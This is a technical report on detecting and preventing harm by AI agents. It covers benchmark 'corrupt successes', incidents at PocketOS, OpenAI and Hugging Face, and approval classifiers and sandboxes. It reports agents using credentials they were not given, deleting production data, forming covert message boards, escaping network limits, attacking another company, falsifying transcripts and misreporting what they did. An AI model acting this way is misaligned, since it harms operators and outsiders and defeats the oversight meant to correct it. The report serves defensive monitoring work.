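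Code that reads the outside system directly does better than an LLM judge, where such code is available. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two methods on 120 tasks for agents that operate desktop software. Code that read the application's state agreed with human reviewers on 113 tasks, and an LLM judge agreed on 95. In tests on phone apps, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges accepted failed runs because the final screen resembled the right one, the agent had done part of the task, or the judges overlooked a condition such as "cheapest".

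*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge helps most when it reads evidence the agent did not use. In run C, a judge that receives the payment service's ledger along with the trace can detect the missing refund. Ordinary code can make that comparison too, so the judge is more useful for claims that code can't easily check, such as a promise to call back.

### Rule-breaking in runs that count as successes

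An end-state check would catch run C but not run D. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for corrupt successes in τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It read the policy, the expected outcome and the full transcript, and assessed each run on six criteria:

- the agent's actions followed the policy
- its statements about the policy were correct
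- its claims about what it had done matched its tool calls
- the data it gave the customer matched what its tools had returned
- it respected the customer's stated wishes
- it answered the customer's questions

A successful run that failed any of the six counted as corrupt. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In retail, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% when only clean runs counted, and Mistral's fell from 68% to 16%. Mistral ranked above Kimi by ordinary success rate but below it by clean successes.

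One customer in these tests falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked her up and found she was a regular member. It then handed the case to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as the test required, so the run counted as a success. A real employee who trusted the note might have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

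In another run, the agent rebooked a customer correctly but told him his connecting flight left at 5 p.m., when it actually left at 11 p.m. When the airline's system rejected the voucher he had asked to use, the agent switched to his gift card without asking him. The end state matched in this case too.

The three researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. They did not do the same for the runs the judge had passed, so it may have missed other corrupt runs. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which could have made its results look better than those of the other two models.

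*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then has LLM judges check each trace against them. For one airline task, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the order of its steps. Checking a run cost about two cents and took a little over two minutes.

AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, but most of the violations were trivial. Of the 723 it found across all of Claude's runs, 449 were cases in which the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions prohibited. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 runs had only this fault. In one example, AgentPex also flagged the agent's remark that the customer's itinerary "now makes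 more sense".

Other violations were more serious. Seven times, agents based on o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity, the same fault as in run D. The other two models never did this, but all three had similar success rates, so an operator comparing only those rates would have missed the difference.

AgentPex can't replace checking the end state. Its scores for how well agents followed the rules about messages predicted task failure with an AUROC of only 0.68, and Sharma and colleagues note that the conversation often doesn't show whether the database is wrong.

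### Why the estimates range from 1% to 83%

Other researchers have found far fewer corrupt successes. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used code to check successful runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks and found that 95% to 99% contained no violations. Yu also found violations in 71 of 570 successful runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads.

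| Study | Successful runs | Share with a violation | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three domains | 83% (48 of 58) | Any rule in the instructions, including message format |
| Cao and colleagues | Three models, airline and retail | 27 to 78% | Actions and statements, on six criteria |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4, retail | 22% (52 of 239) | Actions that broke one of 11 rules |
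| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4, airline | 17% (17 of 98) | Actions that broke one of 16 rules |
| Yu | AgentDojo | 12% (71 of 570) | Actions that broke a short security policy |
| Yu | Airline, nothing blocked | 5% (10 of 189) | Actions that broke one of 16 rules |
| Yu | Airline, with a program blocking forbidden calls | 1% (1 of 152) | Actions that broke one of 16 rules |

Differences between the models explain part of this range, but the choice of rules also matters a great deal. Cao and colleagues used six criteria, only one of which covers whether the agent's actions followed the policy. The other five concern what the agent told the customer or whether it did what the customer wanted. If we count only the agent's actions and decisions that broke the policy, a rough recalculation from their breakdown of the airline runs lowers the share of corrupt successes from 27% to about 11% for GPT-5,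 from 38% to about 15% for Kimi and from 78% to about 29% for Mistral.

The broader criteria still catch failures that no rule about actions would, such as the statement that misinformed the customer who expected a 5 p.m. flight. But an operator who reads that 78% of an agent's successes are corrupt should first find out how many involve a wrong payment and how many involve a badly explained baggage rule.

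How researchers interpret a single rule can change the number of violations they find. The τ²-bench policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes anything. Yu and colleagues required a separate confirmation for each change, so if a customer answered "yes" to a list of three changes, the second and third counted as violations. If one "yes" covers the whole list, the violations in their table fall from 17 to about 9 of the 98 airline successes, and from 52 to about 24 of the 239 retail successes.

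The number of successes that broke a rule also depends on how the benchmark tests for success. τ²-bench compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change to a booking usually makes the run fail. AgentDojo checks whether the agent completed the user's task, so an agent that also carries out the attacker's instructions can still pass. The stricter τ²-bench test excludes many of the runs that broke a rule, which partly explains why Yu found so few among the airline successes.

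A checker can also be wrong. In 26 of the 71 AgentDojo runs flagged for a violation, the user had asked for the flagged action, but the rules were too strict to allow it. Excluding those runs lowers the share flagged from 12% to 8%.

End-state tests can also give wrong results. In one of the airline runs that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer had a family emergency, and the agent correctly refused to cancel or change her ticket. It then offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed, and she accepted. The simulation ended before the agent could make the booking, so the database was unchanged and the run counted as a success. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have counted as a failure, because whoever wrote the task expected no change to the database.

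Newer models still produce corrupt successes. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients, including one based on GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). In 164 of the 254, the agent acted without a permission it needed. Across all runs, the most common permission violation was exchanging a patient's information without consent.

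### What each signal catches in runs C and D

Benchmarks can check the end state because each task comes with a right answer written in advance. The refund agent's operator has no such answer for each new customer, and may not have full access to the payment service's database. For run C, though, the operator can treat the agent's claim as the expected state and check it in the daily comparison with the ledger.

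To catch run D, the operator can use a rule that every successful call to "create refund" must come after a successful identity check for the same customer. Ordinary code can test this on every trace without a judge or labelled examples. The rule wouldn't catch run C, because that trace contains no refund call to test.

| Signal | Run C: promised refund, never made | Run D: refund without an identity check |
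|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Misses it, because the report is false | Misses it, because the report is true |
| Text classifier | May put it on the list for review, if trained on similar runs | Misses it, because it looks for false claims |
| LLM judge that sees only the request and the reply | Has nothing to check the promise against | Has no way to see the missing check |
| LLM judge told to check every step | Unreliable, because Mohammadi's judge missed most invented promises | Likely to catch it if the judge has the shop's procedure |
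| Comparison of the claim with the ledger | Catches it | Misses it |
| Rule on the order of tool calls | Misses it | Catches it |

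## Cases of real harm by agents, and how each was noticed

Unlike a benchmark, a live system doesn't come with the right answers, so somebody has to notice when an agent does harm. For each case below, an operator would want to know what the services returned to the agent, which record held the evidence, who noticed the harm and how long that took.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Customers relied on this live database, which PocketOS kept with the cloud provider Railway. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

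PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. For this it needed an API token, a key that identifies the caller to the service, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, a single call deleted the production volume and, as far as Crane could tell, all its backups.

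Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request carried a valid token and that the API treated it like a request from any other script. Neither account gives the response code. The only error before the deletion was the credential mismatch, which had harmed nobody. An error tracker would have recorded the mismatch but not the deletion call.

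PocketOS's own software presumably began to fail once the database was gone. That may be how Crane noticed, although he doesn't say. He reports that he had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

That was fast, but it was too late, because Railway's API deleted volumes immediately. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, which would have made noticing within ten minutes early enough. How quickly an operator needs to notice a mistake depends on how long it can still be reversed.

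The best evidence is the command, which both companies published and which names the deleted volume. Crane also asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it matches what led to the action.

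### Whether PocketOS got its data back

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss".

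Later statements supersede this. Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, describes the data as restored "apparently in full" and quotes Crane passing on the news of the recovery. Railway is the main source for the claim that nothing is missing, but both sides agree that the data came back. The remaining harm was the outage, which lasted 30 hours according to the OECD entry, and the emergency work it caused.

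The backups had seemed lost partly because the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, even though Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. Anyone who did a read-back through that dashboard would have wrongly concluded that the backups were gone. Operators who use read-backs to check for damage should therefore find out beforehand what the view they query leaves out.

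### Warnings at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

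OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that people at the company had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The agents had access to Artifactory, a server from which they could install software packages. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

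On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for network services that respond. The responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents carried on for another week, until they overloaded the server and it went down late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and this time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other traces of a takeover. They took the server offline that day, nine days after the takeover began. An ordinary outage had prompted the response that the security alert had failed to prompt. If the agents had sent fewer requests, the server might have stayed up and the takeover could have lasted longer.

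OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes the agents had used, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and that afternoon they started a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the first board or understood why communication between agents mattered. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the first board.

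Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. In June, the alert arrived within about a day and the responders identified its source correctly, but they had no rule about which behaviour should stop a test, so more sensitive detection wouldn't have been enough.

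### How Hugging Face noticed

The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines. The last action investigators recovered was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The attack on the company's systems lasted about 58 hours.

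Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes detection of the attack to a system in which a language model sorts security signals. The combination of several signals revealed the attack. The disclosure gives no exact time of detection, only "earlier this week", which suggests that Monday, about two days after the agents got in.

A more detailed timeline followed on 27 July. According to the IT company noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised the alert level in time. Both accounts can be true if the signals arrived over the weekend and were only combined on Monday. Anzenna, a security vendor, says instead that the software combined the signals correctly but never paged anyone. In either case, the detection tools worked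 but the alert didn't reach a person in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts were part of the problem.

Hugging Face's own logs held only part of the evidence. According to the company's account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on an outside computing service and matched them with Hugging Face's records. Much of the agents' traffic was also encoded. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that investigators found after decoding the traffic. Rules that search logs for suspicious words would have missed most of this evidence.

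Commercial AI models refused to help with the analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open model on its own computers and reports that the model did in hours what would normally take days. An operator that plans to use a model to investigate incidents should test beforehand whether the model will read real attack data.

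The harm was small relative to the agents' access. They read internal data and took credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of changes to the public models and datasets it hosts. According to noze, the later timeline confirms access to five datasets, all containing solutions to security tests.

### How OpenAI learned of its own part

OpenAI read about the attack in Hugging Face's disclosure. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

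Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual calls to the systems that control access rights. The activity was again on OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents had been making attempts since 9 July, and nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and then, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Wu's rule that an alert must not depend on the component whose failure it reports matters even more if an agent can gain control of that component.

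On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

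Hugging Face knew about the damage but not whose agents had caused it, and OpenAI hadn't connected its agents to the damage. Neither company had enough evidence to make the connection alone. They made it through identifiers that appeared in both companies' records, nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems and a week after the attack had ended. When an agent harms an outsider, its operator may not receive a complaint, because the victim doesn't know whom to contact. Operators can make themselves easier to find by having their agents identify themselves in each request, although an agent that escapes its limits may not do so.

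### Traces the agents tried to falsify

The attack also raises doubts about whether the trace is a reliable record. METR, an independent research organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts with a researcher from Redwood Research. Agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found an answer, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. They made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. METR found such falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

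OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records or different attempts, and METR did not set out to verify OpenAI's claims. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report.

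For an operator, 7% is enough to matter. A check that reads only the trace, such as a rule that identity must be verified before a refund, works only if the trace is accurate. The refund agent's harness should therefore write its log somewhere the agent can't reach.

### Who noticed, and after how long

The table gives the time from the first harmful action to the point at which someone, or some monitoring software, noticed it.

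| Case | What the services returned | Record that held the evidence | Who or what noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 24 April | Accepted the deletion; code not disclosed | The agent's command | The founder; how is not disclosed | At most 10 minutes |
| First message board at OpenAI, from 12 May | Accepted the messages | Files on the package server | An internal team | About 2 weeks |
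| Takeover of the package server, from 26 June | Accepted the agents' administrator access | Network data, then the server's accounts and settings | A monitoring tool, then an outage | 1 day to the first alert, 9 to the shutdown |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Accepted most of the known steps, refused some | Logs on an outside service and Hugging Face's own | Hugging Face's security system and staff | About 2 days |
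| The same attack, as seen by OpenAI | As above | Stolen credentials that both companies recognised | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | 9 days |
| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems, from 9 July | Accepted many requests, refused some | Calls to access-control systems | A monitoring tool | 10 days, plus 5.5 hours until OpenAI began to stop the runs |

In Wu's much smaller system, a person reading the output found most of the failures. In the cases in the table, software raised several of the first alerts, mostly through security tools that look for unusual activity. The 4 July outage is the only case in which an ordinary failure alert is known to have helped.

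Operators can't use these cases to estimate how often agents do harm, because they include only harm that people noticed. A missing production database is hard to overlook, and Hugging Face has a security team. An agent that deleted a few old bookings, or broke into a company without a security team, might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had first written a file to the package server on 20 April, and nobody is known to have noticed at the time.

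According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. Until they do, and also publish how many runs they examined, no one can calculate how often these incidents occur.

Public collections of incidents also depend on what people publish. The AI Incident Database, for example, bases its entry on PocketOS (incident 1469) on three reports. Crane's post lists earlier accidents with Cursor, partly from user forums. Such lists, and those of companies that sell monitoring software, are useful for finding cases to investigate, but not for comparing how dangerous different agents are.

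### Whether refused requests would have given a warning

Agents often met a refusal before they did harm. Four examples have a known sequel:

| Refusal | What followed |
|---|---|
| PocketOS: the credential mismatch | The agent deleted the database; the interval is not disclosed |
| 6 July: three requests to outside addresses through OpenAI's package server returned status 400 | Agents reached the internet 35 hours later |
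| 9 July: OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet | The same agent got out by another route |
| 9 July or later: attempts to regain administrator rights on the package server failed | Agents gained them on 13 July |

An error tracker could have recorded all four, but most would have been hard to pick out. METR reports that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI says unstable infrastructure and faulty configurations are hard to avoid at the scale of its training. Harmless runs must therefore have produced refusals too. Neither organisation has published how many, so outsiders can't calculate what share of alerts on refusals would have been real.

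The three requests of 6 July are the most promising. OpenAI had restricted what agents could request from the server only hours earlier, and an agent installing ordinary packages would have had little reason to send them. An alert on attempts to use a route the operator has just closed would probably produce few false alarms, and in this case it would have left more than a day to respond. The port sweep of 27 June also fits, since a sweep normally produces many failed connection attempts. The alert about the sweep did reach people, who decided to let the run continue.

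Alerts on failed logins can catch guessing, but they would have been less useful here. The agents often used real credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online, including 14 Hugging Face user credentials that still worked, so the service registered successful logins by known users. The token at PocketOS was also valid.

Operators could have found many of the agents on the message board by looking for a different kind of failure, tasks that no model has ever solved. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 have never been solved, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. Each of these runs might have looked like an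 ordinary failed attempt, with no error worth an alert. Operators could review a sample of long runs on tasks that no agent ever completes, to repair the tasks and see what the agents try instead.

At PocketOS, the revealing sign was that after one credential failed, the agent used another that nobody had given it for the task. The refund agent's operator could watch for the same sequence, a 401 from the payment service followed by a call with a different key. This is much rarer than a 401 alone, because an agent that behaves properly would report the problem or retry with the key it has. But the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alert sent after the second call would have arrived too late. To prevent such a deletion, the harness would have to check the call before sending it.

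## Reviewing actions for harm, before or after they run

At PocketOS and in run E, the service received a well-formed request with a valid key, so it had no grounds to reject it. A harness that checks calls before sending them would also allow both, unless it could compare them with a written statement of what the agent may do, to whose accounts, and up to what amount. Any monitor for harm depends on such a statement.

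### Writing down what the agent may do

For the refund agent, the statement could look like this:

| Clause | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The agent may look up orders, check identities and create refunds, and nothing else | Changing a customer's password |
| It may refund only orders that belong to the account the customer is logged in to | Run E |
| A refund may not exceed the price of the item the customer complained about | Run B |
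| Refunds above 100 euros need an employee's approval | Run B |
| A successful identity check must come first | Run D |
| The agent may use only the payment key that the harness supplies | Using a key it found elsewhere, as at PocketOS |

Run C breaks none of these clauses, because the agent took no action.

A statement that only allowed the agent to issue refunds would permit run E, because the stranger's order is real and 40 euros is an ordinary amount. The clause must also name the permitted target, which the harness can read from the customer's login.

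Users give a coding agent a new task every time, so nobody can list all its permitted targets in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent handles this in auto mode, where a language model called a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier's instructions include a policy that lists trusted systems, kinds of action to block, and exceptions, all of which the operator can edit. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in.

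The rest of the instructions explain how to interpret the user's request. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to act.

A vague statement will make the monitor's decisions inconsistent. The company behind Cursor runs each test case through its own approval classifier several times. When the classifier allows an action six times and blocks it four times, the cause is usually an underspecified policy or prompt. Other operators can test their own statements the same way.

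### Fixed rules on tools and arguments

The simplest monitor is ordinary code in the harness. When the model requests a tool call, the code checks the tool's name against a list, compares the arguments with set limits and, if necessary, queries a database for a fact such as the owner of an order. It then sends the call, refuses it with a reason or passes it to a person.

Checking a call against fixed rules takes milliseconds plus the time for any query, and the same call always gets the same result. Fixed rules also reduce the number of calls that slower monitors have to check. Claude Code allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without running the classifier, and Cursor handles most cases with lists of allowed commands and sandboxing.

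Rules miss whatever nobody foresaw, and they also can't detect effects that don't appear in the arguments. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the standard command "make clean && make", which follows instructions in a project file. In one project those instructions delete only the build files, but in another they delete the source code and its history, and a rule that checks only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

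Users can also write rules that are far too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve shell commands without asking. Many of these rules approve any Python program, and therefore nearly anything the agent could do. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on.

### Alarms on unusual numbers

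A statistical alarm counts actions over time instead of judging each one. The operator chooses a quantity, such as refunds per hour, euros per day or refunds to one recipient, and uses several weeks of past runs to estimate its normal range. Software alerts someone when the current figure is outside that range.

Suppose the shop's agent pays an average of 20 refunds an hour. If the refunds are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.5 (the square root of 20), so an alarm set at 34 an hour would rarely go off by chance. If a fault made the agent pay 60 refunds an hour, the alarm would go off after about half an hour, when the agent had already paid roughly 30 refunds.

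These alarms cost almost nothing to run, but they need past data for comparison, and an unusual event such as a product recall can set off a false alarm. They miss single harmful actions of ordinary size. They also miss harm that was already common when the operator measured the normal range, such as an agent that has always skipped one identity check in five.

The person who receives the alarm still needs the authorisation statement, because a number can be unusual without being forbidden. OpenAI's responders to the port sweep had no such rule.

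Counting a command's targets is most useful for catching bulk actions. In an internal case Anthropic describes, Claude tried to kill processes on roughly 2,000 pods (units of running software in a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A simple limit on the number of targets per command would probably have stopped them too.

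### A model that reads the sequence of actions

Some harm is visible only across several calls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During internal use, the model sometimes responded to a block by pursuing the same goal through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

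Anthropic's classifier reads less. The harness gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes tool results, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The review then goes as follows:

1. Fixed rules allow the calls that need no review.
2. For the rest, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
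3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second look reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

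A person may not be available to take over at the last step. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a scheduled run on Anthropic's cloud that reaches the limit waits until someone opens the session and answers. Operators who schedule overnight runs should therefore also set up alerts for waiting runs.

Reading every sequence is the most expensive of the three methods. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all outside use of its model GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

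### The deleted volume and the stranger's refund

The three monitors give different results on the PocketOS deletion and run E:

| Monitor | Deletion of the production volume | Run E: 40 euros to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Block it if the code compares the volume's identifier with a list of test volumes | Block it if the code compares the order's owner with the customer's login |
| Alarm on unusual numbers | Goes off if the agent rarely deletes volumes, but only after the deletion | Misses it |
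| Model that reads the sequence | Likely to block it, because the agent used a key from an unrelated file and nobody had asked for a deletion | Depends on what the model can read |

A rule based on the tool's name may not be enough to identify the deletion. If the agent has a general tool for running commands, deletions and harmless queries both appear under the same name. The rule also has to check the volume's identifier, because the agent mistakenly treated the target as part of the test environment.

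An alarm can't detect run E because its numbers are normal. The shop owed one refund of 40 euros, and the agent paid one for that amount. The stranger had probably never received a refund before, but neither had most customers.

Anthropic gives two examples, adapted from its internal incident log, that closely resemble these calls. In one, an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other keys. In the other, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Anthropic designed the classifier to block both actions, the second because the user had never specified which job to cancel.

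By the same logic, the classifier would block run E if the customer had given only her name, but it would also block the correct refund for every other customer who gave only a name. It doesn't receive tool results, so it can't distinguish a search that returned one matching customer from a search that returned two. A model that received the results could detect the second customer, though it might still be unable to identify which of them had written in. The comparison with the login takes less computation and is more accurate. For customers without a login, the agent could ask for an order number or hand the case to an employee.

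### Running a command in a copy first

When a command's effects depend on other files, the harness can check what the command does before allowing it. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, then runs the command in the workspace without network access. It records which files changed, which connections the command attempted and what it printed, and condenses this into a short report. A separate model compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

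The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, so blocking that version is always a mistake.

| Who reviewed the commands | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71.6% | – |
| CARE, which uses fixed rules and a model for unclear cases | 69.6% | 2.0% |
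| Auto mode, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| The agent itself, after each command (YoloFS) | 35.3% | – |
| Caper's model without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model prevented harm mainly by treating every command as suspect. Asking it to predict the command's effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

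These tasks favour Caper because the researchers designed them to hide the harm from anyone who reads only the text. The gap was smaller on SABER, another group's benchmark, where 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no review. The auto mode results also come from a classifier model that Anthropic doesn't use.

Caper's median delay was 3.2 seconds per approval, and its cost was about two cents per task. But it can only undo changes inside the workspace. At PocketOS, the sandbox would have stopped the request from reaching Railway, and the report would have shown an attempted connection, but not what the request would have deleted. The refund agent can't try out a payment this way either. Its nearest equivalent is a preview, in which the harness gets the order's owner and the amount from the payment service before it sends the refund.

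### Reversibility and timing

Reviewing an agent's actions after a run costs less than reviewing each call before it executes, because the reviewer can check a sample of runs instead of all of them. It also doesn't delay the agent, and the reviewer can see how the run ended. But if the agent has permanently deleted something, the reviewer can only report the loss.

Caper was compared with YoloFS, which gives the agent a summary of the changes after each command and lets it undo them. Three of the 66 runs in which the agent undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it never did. Undoing usually worked, but the agent often failed to see that it was necessary. Because the agent was reviewing its own work, the test can't show how well an independent reviewer would do after the commands had run. On SABER, YoloFS did no better than having no review (21.2% and 19.7%), which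 Wu and colleagues attribute to irreversible harm such as leaked credentials.

A later review is therefore enough only while the action can still be undone. Because Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, a daily review is enough on weekdays. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reviews it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data may be gone.

The shop can similarly delay refunds by holding them in a queue for a few hours and checking them against its order database before releasing them. This only works if the agent can't skip the queue. Likewise, if data deletion normally has a delay, an agent's key should not let it delete data immediately.

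Narrow credentials limit the damage when every monitor fails, because the service enforces their limits. If the token at PocketOS had covered only web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion. Agents can also ask for more access than they need. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch.

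A key limited to refunds of up to 100 euros would have stopped run B but not run E. To stop run E, the harness would have needed a separate key for each case, valid only for that customer's orders, and many payment services may not offer such keys.

A shop could combine these measures as follows:

| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | There is no change to undo | A sample afterwards |
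| Refund up to 100 euros | Yes, while it is in the queue | Fixed rules before, comparison with the order database during the delay |
| Refund above 100 euros | Yes, while it is in the queue | An employee before |
| Email to a customer | No | Fixed rules and a model before |
| Deletion with a 48-hour delay | Yes, for 48 hours | A model or a person within the delay |
| Immediate deletion | No | An employee before, or a key that doesn't allow it |

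A lookup changes nothing, but it can expose private data, so the rule about whose orders the agent may open should apply to lookups too.

### How well people review actions beforehand

Asking a person to approve every call is less safe than it sounds, because people stop paying attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern harmless commands. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned offers better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

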